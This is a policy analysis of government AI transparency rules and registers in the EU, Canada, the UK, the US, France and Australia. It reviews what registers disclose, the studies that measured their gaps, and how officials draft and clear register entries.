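An outsider reading such an entry for a benefits score would learn that the system exists, who runs it, who supplied it and roughly how it works. The form has no field for the legal basis, the cost, the route of appeal or measured errors. The instructions for use should contain some information on accuracy, but those figures come from the supplier and may not match the results in a particular agency.

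Much less information is available about a system whose provider decides that it is not high-risk. *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), an article by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the Commission's proposal to drop registration for these systems failed. The European Union instead shortened the required database entry. The provider still has to name the condition that takes the system out of the high-risk category, but no longer has to summarise why the condition applies or list the countries where the system is in use. Regulators can ask for the full reasoning, but a journalist who suspects that a company has misclassified a system cannot get it from the database. The database also does not show which public bodies use the system, because they only register their use of high-risk systems.

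### The closed section for policing and migration

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section of the database that only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can see. The Act does not even require a public count of the entries, so a member of parliament could not use the database to learn whether the police had registered any systems.

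These entries are also shorter than the public ones. They omit the description of the data and operating logic, the instructions for use, and the summaries of both impact assessments. The need for secrecy might justify closing the section to the public, but it does not explain why the entries available to supervisors should contain less information. Supervisors can obtain the missing documents, but they have to ask for them.

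Even if everyone complied, the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* would not show the public police and border systems, private companies' uses, or the many government systems that are not on the Act's list. The description on its home page, a "comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU", therefore overstates its coverage. The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the public part of the database to be accessible, easy to navigate and machine-readable.

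### What regulators can see

Market surveillance authorities have the widest access. The Act entitles them to the documentation and to the data sets the provider used for training and testing. According to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, they can also obtain the source code, but only if they need it to assess the system's compliance and if tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient.

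Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights also have a right to information under the Act. Since the Omnibus, they send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must answer without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the documents from the provider or deployer. A slow market surveillance authority could therefore hold up an investigation. But the Omnibus also states that these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question an agency or company directly. The change therefore mainly affects bodies without strong national powers, which depend on the market surveillance authority to cooperate.

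### What affected people can ask

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a limited right to an explanation. A person can ask the deployer of a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. National or EU law can make exceptions, and the article does not apply where other EU law already gives the same right.

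Such an explanation might be enough for the single parent in the invented fraud-score example to correct the double entry in her wage record. But Article 86 does not entitle her to error rates for single parents or to a test of the system with different inputs, so it would do little to support a discrimination claim.

### Dates in force

Under the original Act, most of these rules would have applied from 2 August 2026. The standards that explain how to comply and many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were behind schedule, so the European Union postponed parts of the Act in July 2026.

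| Duty | Who has it | Who gets the information | Start date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider | Regulators, and a certifier where the Act requires one | 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | Regulator; the public gets a summary | 2 December 2027 |
| Registration | Provider and public deployer | The public, except for the closed section | 2 August 2026, with little effect so far |
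| Access for authorities | Regulators request it from providers or deployers | Regulators and fundamental rights bodies | 2 August 2026, with little effect so far |
| Explanation | Deployer | The affected person | 2 August 2026, with little effect so far |

The dates in the last three rows are misleading on their own. The Omnibus did not postpone those articles, so they formally apply. But they mostly concern high-risk systems, and the article that classifies a system as high-risk is postponed until December 2027. An agency that had not registered any systems in December 2026 would therefore have a good argument that registration was not yet required.

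The high-risk rules do not apply to a system already in service when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. If CNAF's 2026 score is high-risk and the agency does not significantly change its design, the Act would not require a fundamental rights impact assessment for it until then, more than four years after the agency began using it. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so a ministry could install a program in 2029 and still be exempt if the supplier had lawfully sold the first copy before December 2027.

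### Penalties under the Act

A provider that breaks its duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The same maximum applies to deployers that break theirs, including public bodies that fail to register. The Act's list of fines does not include the fundamental rights impact assessment, so any penalty for skipping it must come from national law.

Each country decides whether and to what extent its authorities may fine public bodies. If a country rules out such fines, a ministry that fails to register would face at most an order or a warning, although the company that sold it the system could still be fined.

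### The criticism that the Act protects secrecy

In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) argue that the EU AI Act replaces disclosure with explanations that the regulated party controls. The provider decides what outsiders see, and nobody outside checks whether its account is accurate. They think this gives suppliers and public bodies opportunities and incentives to remain opaque, and that the Act's secrecy rules prevent those who do see more from speaking about it. They consider disclosure of original material necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

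These criticisms addressed the Commission's original proposal. The final Act is more open because it requires public bodies to register their use, assess its effects on fundamental rights, and explain individual decisions. But the main criticism still applies. Of the systems on the Act's list, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, may need a certificate from an outside body. The provider of a benefits-scoring system assesses its own compliance and writes its own database entry. The deployer writes both the impact assessment and the summary that the public reads. A regulator may check these documents, but the Act does not require one to do so before publication.

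Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). It makes an exception where the EU's trade secrets directive permits disclosure, such as to expose wrongdoing in the public interest.

In *Secrecy Without Oversight* (2025), Gauci, a partner in a Maltese law firm, goes further than Busuioc and colleagues and argues that companies can use trade secrecy claims to obstruct the regulators themselves. The text of the law only partly supports this. Article 78 governs how authorities treat information they have obtained and does not allow a company to refuse them documents. But a company could still dispute whether a regulator needs the source code, and a small authority might give up.

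*High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025) examines the Act as a form of qualified transparency, in which oversight bodies see what the public may not. De Laat recommends a similar arrangement, but Article 78 makes it harder for the public to judge the regulator's work. A regulator can announce that a score treats single parents unfairly, but it may have to withhold the variable responsible if the supplier regards its model as a trade secret.

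### How Canada turns answers into duties

Canada ties the duties of federal departments to a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. As the OECD notes, a department must complete it before it deploys an automated decision system, and must publish the results. The duties are in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, issues. In 2025 the scoring worked as follows:

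1. The department answers questions about the project, the algorithm, the decision, its effects and the data. Riskier answers receive more points, for example if the clients are particularly vulnerable or the algorithm is hard to explain. The total is the raw impact score.
2. It answers further questions about consultation and safeguards, such as tests of data quality and a process for appeals. Here, better safeguards receive more points. The total is the mitigation score.
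3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, the department reduces the raw impact score by 15%. Otherwise the raw score stands.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum impact score, gives the impact level. Up to 25% is level I, 26% to 50% is level II, 51% to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV.

Suppose a Canadian department wants a program to refuse doubtful benefit claims without an official's involvement. To keep the numbers simple, assume the questionnaire has a maximum of 200 impact points and 100 mitigation points. The department's answers give it 110 impact points, or 55% of the maximum, and 78 mitigation points. It would need 80 mitigation points to lower its score, so the score stays at 55% and the project is at level III.

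The department then adds some safeguards and reaches 82 mitigation points. It can now take 15% off its impact score:

110 × 0.85 = 93.5, and 93.5 / 200 = 46.75%.

The project drops to level II.

At level II the program could refuse claims on its own, but at level III a human has to make the final decision. The department must also give people an explanation with every refusal at level III, while at level II they have to ask for one. Both levels require the department to get a review by at least one outside expert or body.

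Four mitigation points therefore determine whether an official must look at each refusal, though the decision is equally serious for the claimant either way. But the reduction is 15% of the raw score, so it can lower a level III project to level II only if that score is below about 59%. A project at 65% would fall to about 55% and remain at level III.

The department answers the questions itself, so it has an incentive to answer in a way that earns those last few points. Because the answers are published, outsiders can compare them with what they know about the program and may notice this. The directive exempts national security systems, so outsiders cannot make that comparison for them, and it does not bind provinces or cities. A department that breaks the directive faces internal administrative measures rather than a fine.

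### When the British standard became mandatory

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires public bodies to publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. Redbox arguably did neither, so the standard may not have required the record published for it.

Official sources give both 2024 and 2025 as the year the standard became mandatory. The government announced in February 2024 that it would become a requirement for central government departments, and published the policy on its scope and exemptions that December. The policy also covers arm's-length bodies, which are public agencies at some distance from ministers, if they provide public services or deal directly with the public. The government applied the standard in stages, starting with the main departments. For departments,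 2024 is the best single date, and 2025 probably refers to the extension to other bodies.

Local councils and police forces can publish records under the standard but do not have to, even though they make many of the decisions that affect people most. The OECD's description of the standard as binding on public-sector organisations is therefore too broad. The exemptions resemble those in the Freedom of Information Act and include national security. A body can also publish a shortened record that leaves out the sensitive parts.

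Government policy requires departments to publish their records, but no act of parliament does. A claimant therefore has no statute to cite if a department fails to publish, and no regulator can fine the department for it. A minister could also narrow the scope of the policy without a vote in parliament.

### The United States, France and Australia

The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses for five years and to make them public where possible. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires agencies to update the inventories every year. It also requires tests and an impact assessment for "high-impact" systems, roughly those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish an inventory. These rules do not cover state and local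 governments, which run many of the country's benefits and policing systems.

In France, public bodies with at least 50 staff must publish online the rules of the main algorithms on which they base individual decisions. Each such decision must include a notice telling the person that an algorithm contributed to it. On request, the agency must explain which data it used, where the data came from, how it weighted them in that person's case, and how much the algorithm contributed to the decision. This is more than Article 86 of the AI Act requires, and the duty also covers simple rule-based programs.

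But French agencies may withhold information if disclosing it would harm national defence, public safety or the detection of offences. An agency that uses a fraud score can argue that publishing the score's variables would help fraudsters. It can also argue that a score used only to select people for inspection is not the basis of a decision about them. How much agencies must disclose about systems like CNAF's depends on whether courts accept these arguments.

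Australian agencies must publish a transparency statement. According to the OECD, the statement explains an agency's overall use of AI rather than recording each system. An agency can write that it uses AI to detect fraud without saying how many programs do so or whom they affect. The central repository that put Australia among the OECD's three countries is a separate, internal tool, so it doesn't give the public the information missing from the statements. In late 2025 the government added a requirement for impact assessments of certain uses. The policy exempts the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies.

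France has the most direct sanction of these countries. If an agency makes a fully automated decision and omits the notice, the decision is void. The person affected can invoke this without waiting for a regulator, and the agency has a reason to comply because it would otherwise have to decide again. The sanction does not cover decisions in which an official takes part, or an agency's failure to publish its rules online.

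| Rules | What the public gets | Main gaps in coverage | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | An entry for each registered system, with summaries of impact assessments | Police and migration systems; systems not on the Act's list | Fines, but each country decides whether public bodies can receive them |
| Canada | Results of the impact assessment | National security; provinces and cities | Internal administrative measures |
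| United Kingdom | A record for each tool in scope | National security; councils and police forces | No statutory penalty |
| United States | An inventory for each agency | Defense Department and intelligence agencies; states and cities | No fine |
| France | The rules of the main algorithms, and explanations on request | Protected secrets, including the detection of offences; bodies with fewer than 50 staff | A fully automated decision without notice is void |
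| Australia | A general statement from each agency | Defence and intelligence agencies | No fine |

Outsiders cannot tell from these texts whether agencies comply. A ministry can satisfy the AI Act's form with two vague sentences about its impact assessment or with two informative pages, and it can also register nothing. To find out which it did, outsiders have to read the published records and compare them with the systems the ministry actually runs.

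## What registers and inventories contain

Das and Guha compared 8,368 public AI records from 72 countries, the largest such comparison so far. Between 26 June and 11 July 2026, they searched for national registers, excluding those of single cities and agencies, and added international collections. They translated the records into English with GPT-5 and sorted each register's columns into 23 common fields, such as the responsible organisation, the data a system uses and its legal basis, to see which fields each register has and how often agencies fill them in.

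Das and Guha give the number of registers as 17, but their statistics use 16. They found 17 national sources and dropped three, because Australia's is open only to members and China's and India's can be searched but not downloaded. They kept the other 14 and added the European Commission's Public Sector Tech Watch, a list from the Policy Innovation Lab and one from the US Agency for International Development, for a total of 17. They merged the last two because both came from the same source, which left 16 registers and the 120 pairs (16 × 15 / 2) they report comparing.

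The total counts records, and one system can appear in several lists. The American inventory alone supplies 3,611 records, or 43% of the total.

### What the forms ask for and what agencies fill in

Every register gives a system's name and the responsible organisation. Fifteen give the type of technology, and 14 describe the system and give its stage, such as pilot or in operation. Far fewer include information that would help someone challenge a system. By Das and Guha's count, only the American inventory has a field for appeals. Only the Dutch and American registers have a field for risks, only the French and Dutch have one for the legal basis, and only the French and American have one for external evaluation.

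These counts miss at least one country, the United Kingdom. Its record for Redbox, a writing assistant for civil servants, has a field for "appeals and review", and the British form also covers risks. Das and Guha may have used only the index of the British records, which readers can filter by organisation, function and stage. That would also explain why they found the records almost completely filled in. Adding the United Kingdom would raise the counts to two registers for appeals and three for risks, out of 16.

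Argentina's register has only five of the 23 fields, and none of them covers routes of appeal. This is a structural omission, and the form's designers would have to add a field to fix it. The American inventory has the field, but agencies often leave it blank. This is a reporting omission, so a journalist or a member of Congress can ask the agency why it did not answer.

The American inventory has 21 of the 23 fields, more than any other, but on average agencies filled in only 54.9% of them, the lowest rate of all. Argentina's five fields and Singapore's eight are always complete. The average American record still has 11 or 12 completed fields (54.9% of 21 is about 11.5), more than any record in Argentina or Singapore can have.

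If each register counts equally, structural omissions, where the form has no field for the information, account for most of what is missing. Sixteen registers with 23 fields each would have 368 fields, but Das and Guha counted only 187. Agencies had completed 115 of those in every record and left only 24 blank in more than half of the records.

Das and Guha also tested whether governments that started registers at about the same time chose similar fields. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of fields two forms have in common divided by the number that at least one of them has. The average over all pairs was 0.53, so someone comparing two countries can expect only about half of the fields to match. Chile and Colombia had the most similar forms, at 0.85, and the least similar pair scored 0.21. Pairs of registers that started within two years of each other averaged 0.540, and the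 other pairs averaged 0.504. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time, so there is no good evidence that registers are converging.

The registers also differ in what they count. In the Netherlands, 91% of the records describe systems in operation, while in Colombia 65.5% describe systems still in development. Singapore's source lists technologies on offer, almost half of them from one university. In the United States, NASA supplies 14.6% of the records, and the top five organisations supply 58.2%. The number of records is therefore a poor measure of how much a government uses AI, and an even poorer measure of how many of its systems affect citizens.

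### Two lists of the same country's systems

For some countries, both a national register and an international collection list AI systems. Das and Guha checked how far these lists agree. They found 490 possible matches by comparing names, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions, then reviewed them by hand and confirmed 81.

For each pair of lists they again calculated Jaccard similarity, this time with systems instead of fields:

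overlap = records in both lists / distinct records in either list.

Norway's register has 179 records and Public Sector Tech Watch has 65 for Norway. Together they contain 196 distinct records, of which 48 (24.5%) appear in both.

| Country | National register | Tech Watch | In both | Distinct records | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 196 | 0.245 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 183 | 0.093 |
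| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 | 262 | 0.023 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 1,666 | 0.005 |

Norway's national register lacks 17 of the records in Tech Watch, while Tech Watch lacks 131 of those in the register, a difference that the single figure for Norway does not show.

The Dutch figure is low partly because the national register is much longer than Tech Watch's Dutch list. Even if the register contained all 168 of Tech Watch's Dutch records, the overlap would be only 168 / 1,507 = 0.11. But length does not explain why only nine of the 168 had a match, or why the two British lists, which are almost equally long, share six records.

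Two lists can each follow their own rules and have no entries in common, so a lack of overlap does not prove that either is wrong. About 41% of Tech Watch records describe pilots, whereas the Dutch register consists mostly of systems in operation. One list may also treat a platform as a single system while the other lists each of its uses, or one may be a year older. Das and Guha rejected every doubtful match, so the real overlap may be higher than they confirmed.

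A high overlap would not prove that the lists are complete either, since both could leave out the police. To show that a register has a gap, an outsider needs evidence from another source, such as an audit, of a system that meets the register's criteria but is missing from it.

### Canada's first federal register

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. It has 409 entries from 42 institutions, in a government with more than 200 departments and agencies. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all the entries in *Bureaucratic Silences*. They counted the systems by stage, supplier and intended user, then coded the descriptions with a framework that covers the algorithm, the organisation around it and the judgement left to officials. The first author did the initial coding and all four discussed unclear cases, but they did not measure how often separate readers would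 have agreed.

They found that 86.3% of the systems are for government employees. About 44% were in development and 39% in production. Departments had built 43.3% themselves and bought 38.1% from suppliers. Microsoft was the most common supplier, with 46 systems. About a fifth of the entries mention personal information, and almost a quarter do not specify any data.

The 86% figure describes only who operates a system, and many systems that only officials operate have serious consequences for other people. For example, the Canada Border Services Agency uses SSAName3 to search for names and flag high-risk travellers and goods. The system draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other in the register, and travellers may be questioned because of it. Its entry gives almost no information about how officers review the matches, so a reader cannot tell whether a flag is only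 a hint to the officer or automatically leads to a check.

Das and colleagues found similar gaps in many other entries. Departments rarely described how they train staff to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes. Some called their system a pilot or an experiment, but others described tasks in which errors are inevitable, such as classification and summarising, without mentioning errors. They often wrote about expected gains instead. The entry for ProteBee, a language-model tool for staff, gives the aim of cutting analysis time by at least half but not the actual result.

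Few entries mentioned a completed Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the questionnaire that determines a Canadian department's duties. Das and colleagues see a gap between the rules and practice, and cite another count that found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. Departments must complete an assessment only for systems that make or support administrative decisions, and many tools in the register only help staff write, translate or search, so these figures do not show how many departments broke the rules.

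The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool that the immigration department uses to process visa and permit applications. Researchers and lawyers have discussed Chinook for years. The department may have left it out or described it under another name. Either way, an applicant who searches for Chinook will find nothing. A field for a system's earlier or common names would solve part of this problem and would take little work to add.

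Das and colleagues acknowledge that they studied descriptions and did not inspect the systems or watch anyone use them, which limits some of their conclusions. For example, they argue that frontline staff have to deal with the uncertainty that departments leave out of the register. That is plausible, but a department that wrote nothing about training may still train its staff well, and one that promised human review may not carry it out. The study is strong evidence about what the public can learn from the register, but weak evidence about how officials work. To learn how they work, someone would have to interview staff or examine their decisions.

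### Finding and reading the Australian statements

Australian agencies publish general statements about their use of AI. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) tested how hard these were to find in August 2025, six months after the publication deadline. They found no public list of the statements or of the agencies required to publish them. They wrote a program to search government websites through Google, then searched individual agencies' sites with a program and by hand. The government recommends linking to the statement from the site's main menu, but very few agencies had done so.

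The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which is responsible for the policy, later gave the researchers its own list of 92 agencies. The researchers understood that the DTA considered all of them compliant. One was the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which stopped operating in 2014. The researchers could not find its website or its statement.

Their final collection had 110 statements, some of them voluntary. They also named 30 public bodies that might have to publish a statement but for which they found none, including the Reserve Bank and the National Disability Insurance Agency. The DTA considers all 30 to be outside the policy, according to *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), an announcement by ADM+S, the research centre behind the study. The DTA's position is reasonable for these two, because both are corporate Commonwealth entities,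 a legal category that the policy encourages but does not require to publish. But the National Disability Insurance Agency decides on support for disabled people, so its exemption leaves a large gap.

In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) found statements for 101 of the 173 bodies they considered eligible, or 58%, in November 2025. The DTA's figure at about the same time was 100%. Both found roughly the same number of statements, so they disagreed mostly about which bodies were eligible. The public could not settle the disagreement because there was no official list of eligible bodies that anyone could check.

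Weatherall and colleagues then read all 110 statements to see what a member of the public could learn from them:

- 14 agencies wrote that they do not use AI.
- Another 5 were so vague that the researchers could not tell.
- 19 repeated or paraphrased the government's own wording about effects on the public.
- 14 did not address human oversight, although 7 of these agencies use AI.
- 11 did not state that they had appointed an official responsible for AI, and another 7 gave no details about that person.

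The 19 agencies that repeated the official wording had technically answered the question. The Treasury, for instance, wrote that the public does not interact directly with its AI, and is not significantly affected by it, "without human intervention". This could mean that its AI has no contact with the public, that its effects on the public are small, or that they are large but a person is involved. Weatherall and colleagues blame the government's standard, which combines these questions in one sentence, and recommend asking them separately.

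Other agencies used their own wording but were also vague. The Australian Federal Police wrote that it was exploring ways to "enrich data", which the researchers point out could mean removing noise from a recording or predicting who will commit a crime. IP Australia, which handles patents and trade marks, much more helpfully described a fully automated tool that checks trade marks and interacts directly with the public.

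Counting topics can make such documents look better than they are. Pan and colleagues labelled every sentence in their 101 statements and found that 92% of the statements mentioned monitoring. Weatherall and colleagues wrote that very few statements explain how an agency monitors or evaluates its AI. Both can be right, because Pan and colleagues counted any mention of monitoring, while Weatherall and colleagues looked for an actual process. All 101 statements mentioned compliance with regulations, but only 41% defined AI. The median length was just 498 words, yet the typical statement scored at a college reading level on a standard readability formula.

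An agency's definition of AI determines which systems it leaves out. The Australian Taxation Office does not treat rules-based analytics as AI, on the grounds that such programs do not infer how to produce their results. This follows the OECD's definition, but it would also exclude a program like Robodebt, whose central flaw was a simple averaging rule. Pan and colleagues note that an agency could even use a statistical model to derive rules from data, write them into an ordinary program, and no longer have to mention it. An agency that reports making no decisions with AI may therefore still make some automatically.

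In March 2026 the DTA published a central register of the statements, as Weatherall and colleagues had recommended. DTA (2026) reported that all 94 agencies bound by the policy had published statements and that another 20 had done so voluntarily. The register makes the statements much easier to find but no more informative, and the DTA's count shows only that each agency has published something. Since December 2025, agencies have also had to keep a register of certain AI uses and assess those uses, but they do not have to describe the register or the assessments in their statements.

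The central register keeps no earlier versions, so readers cannot see what an agency has changed or deleted. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a project that has saved a copy of each statement every day since November 2025. By 12 June 2026 it had recorded 436 changes to 112 statements. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* reports that the department greatly expanded its statement in February 2026, naming its tools and promising that a person would check every output. The department also dropped a sentence about efforts to protect the public from negative effects, a deletion nobody could have asked about without saved copies. The tracker's summary comes from a language model, and the department may simply have replaced a vague promise with a more specific one.

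### How many British records there are

There were 33 British records in January 2025, 18 of them from central government, according to PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025). By early May there were 59, according to Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The total passed 70 later that month.

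Ministers then gave parliament conflicting figures for how many records the government had published. In July 2025 Feryal Clark said over 70, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), a page from a website that reproduces parliamentary answers. In November Ian Murray said "over 36", in an answer on the same website. The lower figure may come from a misreading of the May announcement, in which the Government Digital Service counted 26 new records from central government and its agencies and 10 from devolved and local government, a total of 36.

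By April 2026 there were 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. Das and Guha worked with 133 that summer, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an unofficial and undated collection, has 136 from 73 public bodies. The latest total on the Government Digital Service's progress page is "over 70", from May 2025.

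The number of records more than doubled between May 2025 and April 2026, partly because departments were catching up on tools they already had, so the increase does not mean that the government's use of AI doubled. By December 2025, departments had published records for every tool they had identified by March of that year as within the standard's scope. The target left out the agencies attached to departments and any tool that a department had overlooked or started using after March, so the Government Digital Service overstated the result when it wrote that this gives "a full picture" of data and algorithms in central government services.

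Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) reports that when a member of parliament asked in 2026 whether the government keeps a register of AI systems, Murray pointed to these records. But the standard does not cover every AI system, which also makes comparisons with other countries difficult. Many of the staff tools among Canada's 409 entries would not need a British record, so Canada's higher count is not evidence that it uses more AI or discloses it better.

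### One record of a language-model tool

The Public Sector Fraud Authority, which helps British departments reduce fraud, has a tool for drafting fraud risk assessments. Each assessment sets out the ways people could cheat a government program and how well the existing controls would stop them. According to the description the OECD reproduces in *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, users generate the draft with GPT "by reference to a defined set of source documents". Outside teams that work with the authority can also use the tool.

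A reader can learn from these few lines that the tool exists, that the authority is responsible for it, and that it uses a commercial language model. The tool produces drafts, so it does not decide whether anyone receives a benefit. Because the model works from source documents, it should be less likely to invent risks than if it relied only on its training. A reader can also infer that the program may lose money if a draft misses a weakness, and that officials may demand more proof from honest applicants if it exaggerates one.

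The description gives no idea how often either happens. It does not identify the version of GPT, which matters because a newer model may make different mistakes. It also does not explain who chose the source documents. A collection of past assessments would help the model find familiar kinds of fraud, but might lead it to overlook new ones. The word "draft" suggests that someone checks the text, but an official with ten minutes would check it very differently from one with two days.

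The full British form has fields for some of this information. In 2025 the Government Digital Service revised it to suit language models, and separated the data used to develop a model from the data the model uses in operation. The authority can describe the documents it gives the model, but it cannot fully describe GPT's training data because OpenAI does not publish a full account. Anything the authority writes about accuracy would be its own claim, which readers of the record cannot test.

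An outsider would need some drafts and the matching final assessments to test the tool. If officials had added important risks to 15 of 20 drafts, that would show that the tool misses a lot, but also that officials check its work. If they had changed nothing, the drafts might be excellent, or nobody might have read them carefully. The outsider could find out which by asking experienced investigators to assess the same programs without the tool and comparing the results.

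The tool's effect on a particular person would still be hard to trace. An applicant may have to provide an extra document because officials introduced a control in response to a risk listed in one of these drafts. She can learn from the record that the tool exists, but to find out whether it had anything to do with her case, she would need the assessment for the program she applied to and the history of how officials wrote it.

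## How officials and the public use registers and impact assessments

In Chile, a university does much of the work of finding the government's AI systems. GobLab, a public innovation lab at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, has kept a register since 2021, and its staff search press releases, tenders and official websites for systems. That year, the lab and Chile's Transparency Council also used information requests to collect data on 90 systems, only 11 of which had any publicly available information.

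Arturo Arriagada and Romina Garrido interviewed nine people about three registers: GobLab's, the British one and the European Commission's Public Sector Tech Watch. Three of the nine ran a register, and the others contributed to one or used one. The interviews were for case studies in the same project in which Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena counted the world's registers. Nine interviews are enough to learn how these teams work, but not how typical they are. The British register also had only nine records at the time.

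### Finding systems and deciding what counts

GobLab adds a system only if the institution that uses it has released some information about it. Student assistants, who usually stay three to six months, gather most of the details. The assistants recorded details inconsistently and labelled some ordinary algorithms as AI, which the team has had to correct.

British departments send the central team a report on their algorithmic tools every quarter. These reports can reveal systems that nobody has announced, but only if each department knows what it uses. The Open State Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for open government, found that many Dutch public bodies seemed to lack knowledge of their own algorithms and control over them. According to Open State (2024), the national register contained only 2% of the government algorithms with a serious impact after two years. That percentage is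 rough because the foundation had to estimate the total.

Officials also have to decide which programs belong in a register. In November 2022, a month before the Dutch register opened, 22 members of its working group met to discuss what "algorithms with impact" meant. Outsiders know this because the Dutch province of Zuid-Holland released a summary of the meeting after a records request.

A government's definition of AI can keep a well-known system out of its register. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that Canada's immigration department maintains that its visa-processing tool Chinook, in use since 2018, is built on Microsoft Excel and is not AI. This may explain why the name Chinook is missing from the federal register. Immigration lawyers worry that officers rely on Chinook's summaries instead of reading the full application, a concern that applies whether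 or not the tool is classed as AI.

Governments also choose when to list a system in a register. The Dutch standard allows officials to register a system that is still in development but does not require it, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026). A recent proposal for a German national register would leave such systems out, so that readers find only systems in use. But citizens would then learn about a system too late to argue against building it.

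### Writing an entry and clearing it for publication

A record under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) usually takes several people a few weeks to draft, and sometimes months, because the form covers too much for any single official to complete. The central team then checks the draft for gaps and unclear passages. "We think of ATRS records as communications products," a member of the team told Arriagada and Garrido. The team expects departments to clear a record much as they would a press release, which typically involves the communications, legal and policy teams and senior officials.

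Review by the people who clear press releases probably makes the records easier to read, but these reviewers also look for sentences that could embarrass their department, such as one reporting a high error rate. Arriagada and Garrido did not compare drafts with published records, so it is unclear how much officials remove at this stage.

Two officials at ACM, the Dutch consumer and markets regulator, told the government website NL Digital Government that ACM describes certain algorithms only in broad terms and rewords sensitive details. They said companies that knew exactly how the algorithms worked could undermine its supervision.

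Suppliers often know more about a program than the officials who use it. The Dutch register therefore lets organisations start from a supplier's template, according to Algorithm Register's *Release notes*. This saves a small municipality a lot of work, and identical wording helps readers recognise the same product in different places. But a supplier cannot know how carefully each office checks the output, and an official who copies the text has less reason to think about it.

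The work is considerable even with such help. The Dutch ministries responsible for justice and asylum, which have more than 40 agencies, told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that careful documentation took those agencies substantial effort. All of the agencies had completed their inventories and planned to publish their high-impact algorithms by the end of 2025.

### How record-keeping changes behaviour

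People who have to keep records may change their work to suit the records. In the 1990s the researcher Philip Agre described how organisations break work into units that computers can track, then get employees to work in those units. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same happens when organisations keep records so that others can hold them to account.

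A survey covered 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 considered the changes positive. One respondent wrote that employees "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant".

But 23 of the 100 respondents had seen employees resist or try to evade record-keeping. Most worryingly, one had seen people alter large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and change it back after the audit, so an auditor who saw only the altered records would have found nothing wrong.

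The survey's numbers are weaker evidence about registers than they appear. The respondents came from 21 countries and many sectors, including commerce and finance, and most had no more than five years' experience. They also described all kinds of records, such as automatic logs and notes on software updates, most of which the public never sees. Chappidi and colleagues show that record-keeping can lead to both better habits and false records, but they don't show how often either happens in a ministry that fills in a register.

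### Who reads registers

Visitor numbers would be the simplest evidence of use, but the people who run registers do not always have them. The British team had no access to its visitor numbers when Arriagada and Garrido spoke to it. GobLab checked its numbers about every six months and noticed that most visits followed media appearances, but had not analysed who the visitors were.

In the interviews, the most common users were researchers and other officials. One researcher used GobLab's register to choose cases to study. A woman from a hospital in Melipilla, Chile, asked about another hospital's system and ended up meeting the university team that had helped create it. Such exchanges may save public money, but they have little to do with accountability. Journalists had also used the Chilean register to investigate automated decisions, although Arriagada and Garrido do not name any resulting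 story.

A researcher who used the Public Sector Tech Watch register found during fieldwork that one listed project, at Italy's anti-corruption authority, had never gone beyond a pilot. The researcher doubted that ordinary citizens could understand the register without help from civil society groups.

The Dutch government has studied the readers of its algorithm register. For ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a researcher from the register's project team held 43 video calls with 50 people in May and June 2023. Most calls lasted an hour. The participants clicked through the website while the researcher watched and asked questions.

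Of the 50 participants, 27 thought the site worked well. The most common complaint was about empty or badly completed fields. Some knew that an agency had carried out a data protection impact assessment that its entry did not mention, which made them doubt the rest of the register. Many needed the researcher's help to find the page that lists all the algorithms. A search for "parkeren", the Dutch verb for parking, returned nothing, while "parkeer" returned results. Participants also suggested making it easier to search by organisation, because people with a problem often know which office wrote to them but not the name of its algorithm.

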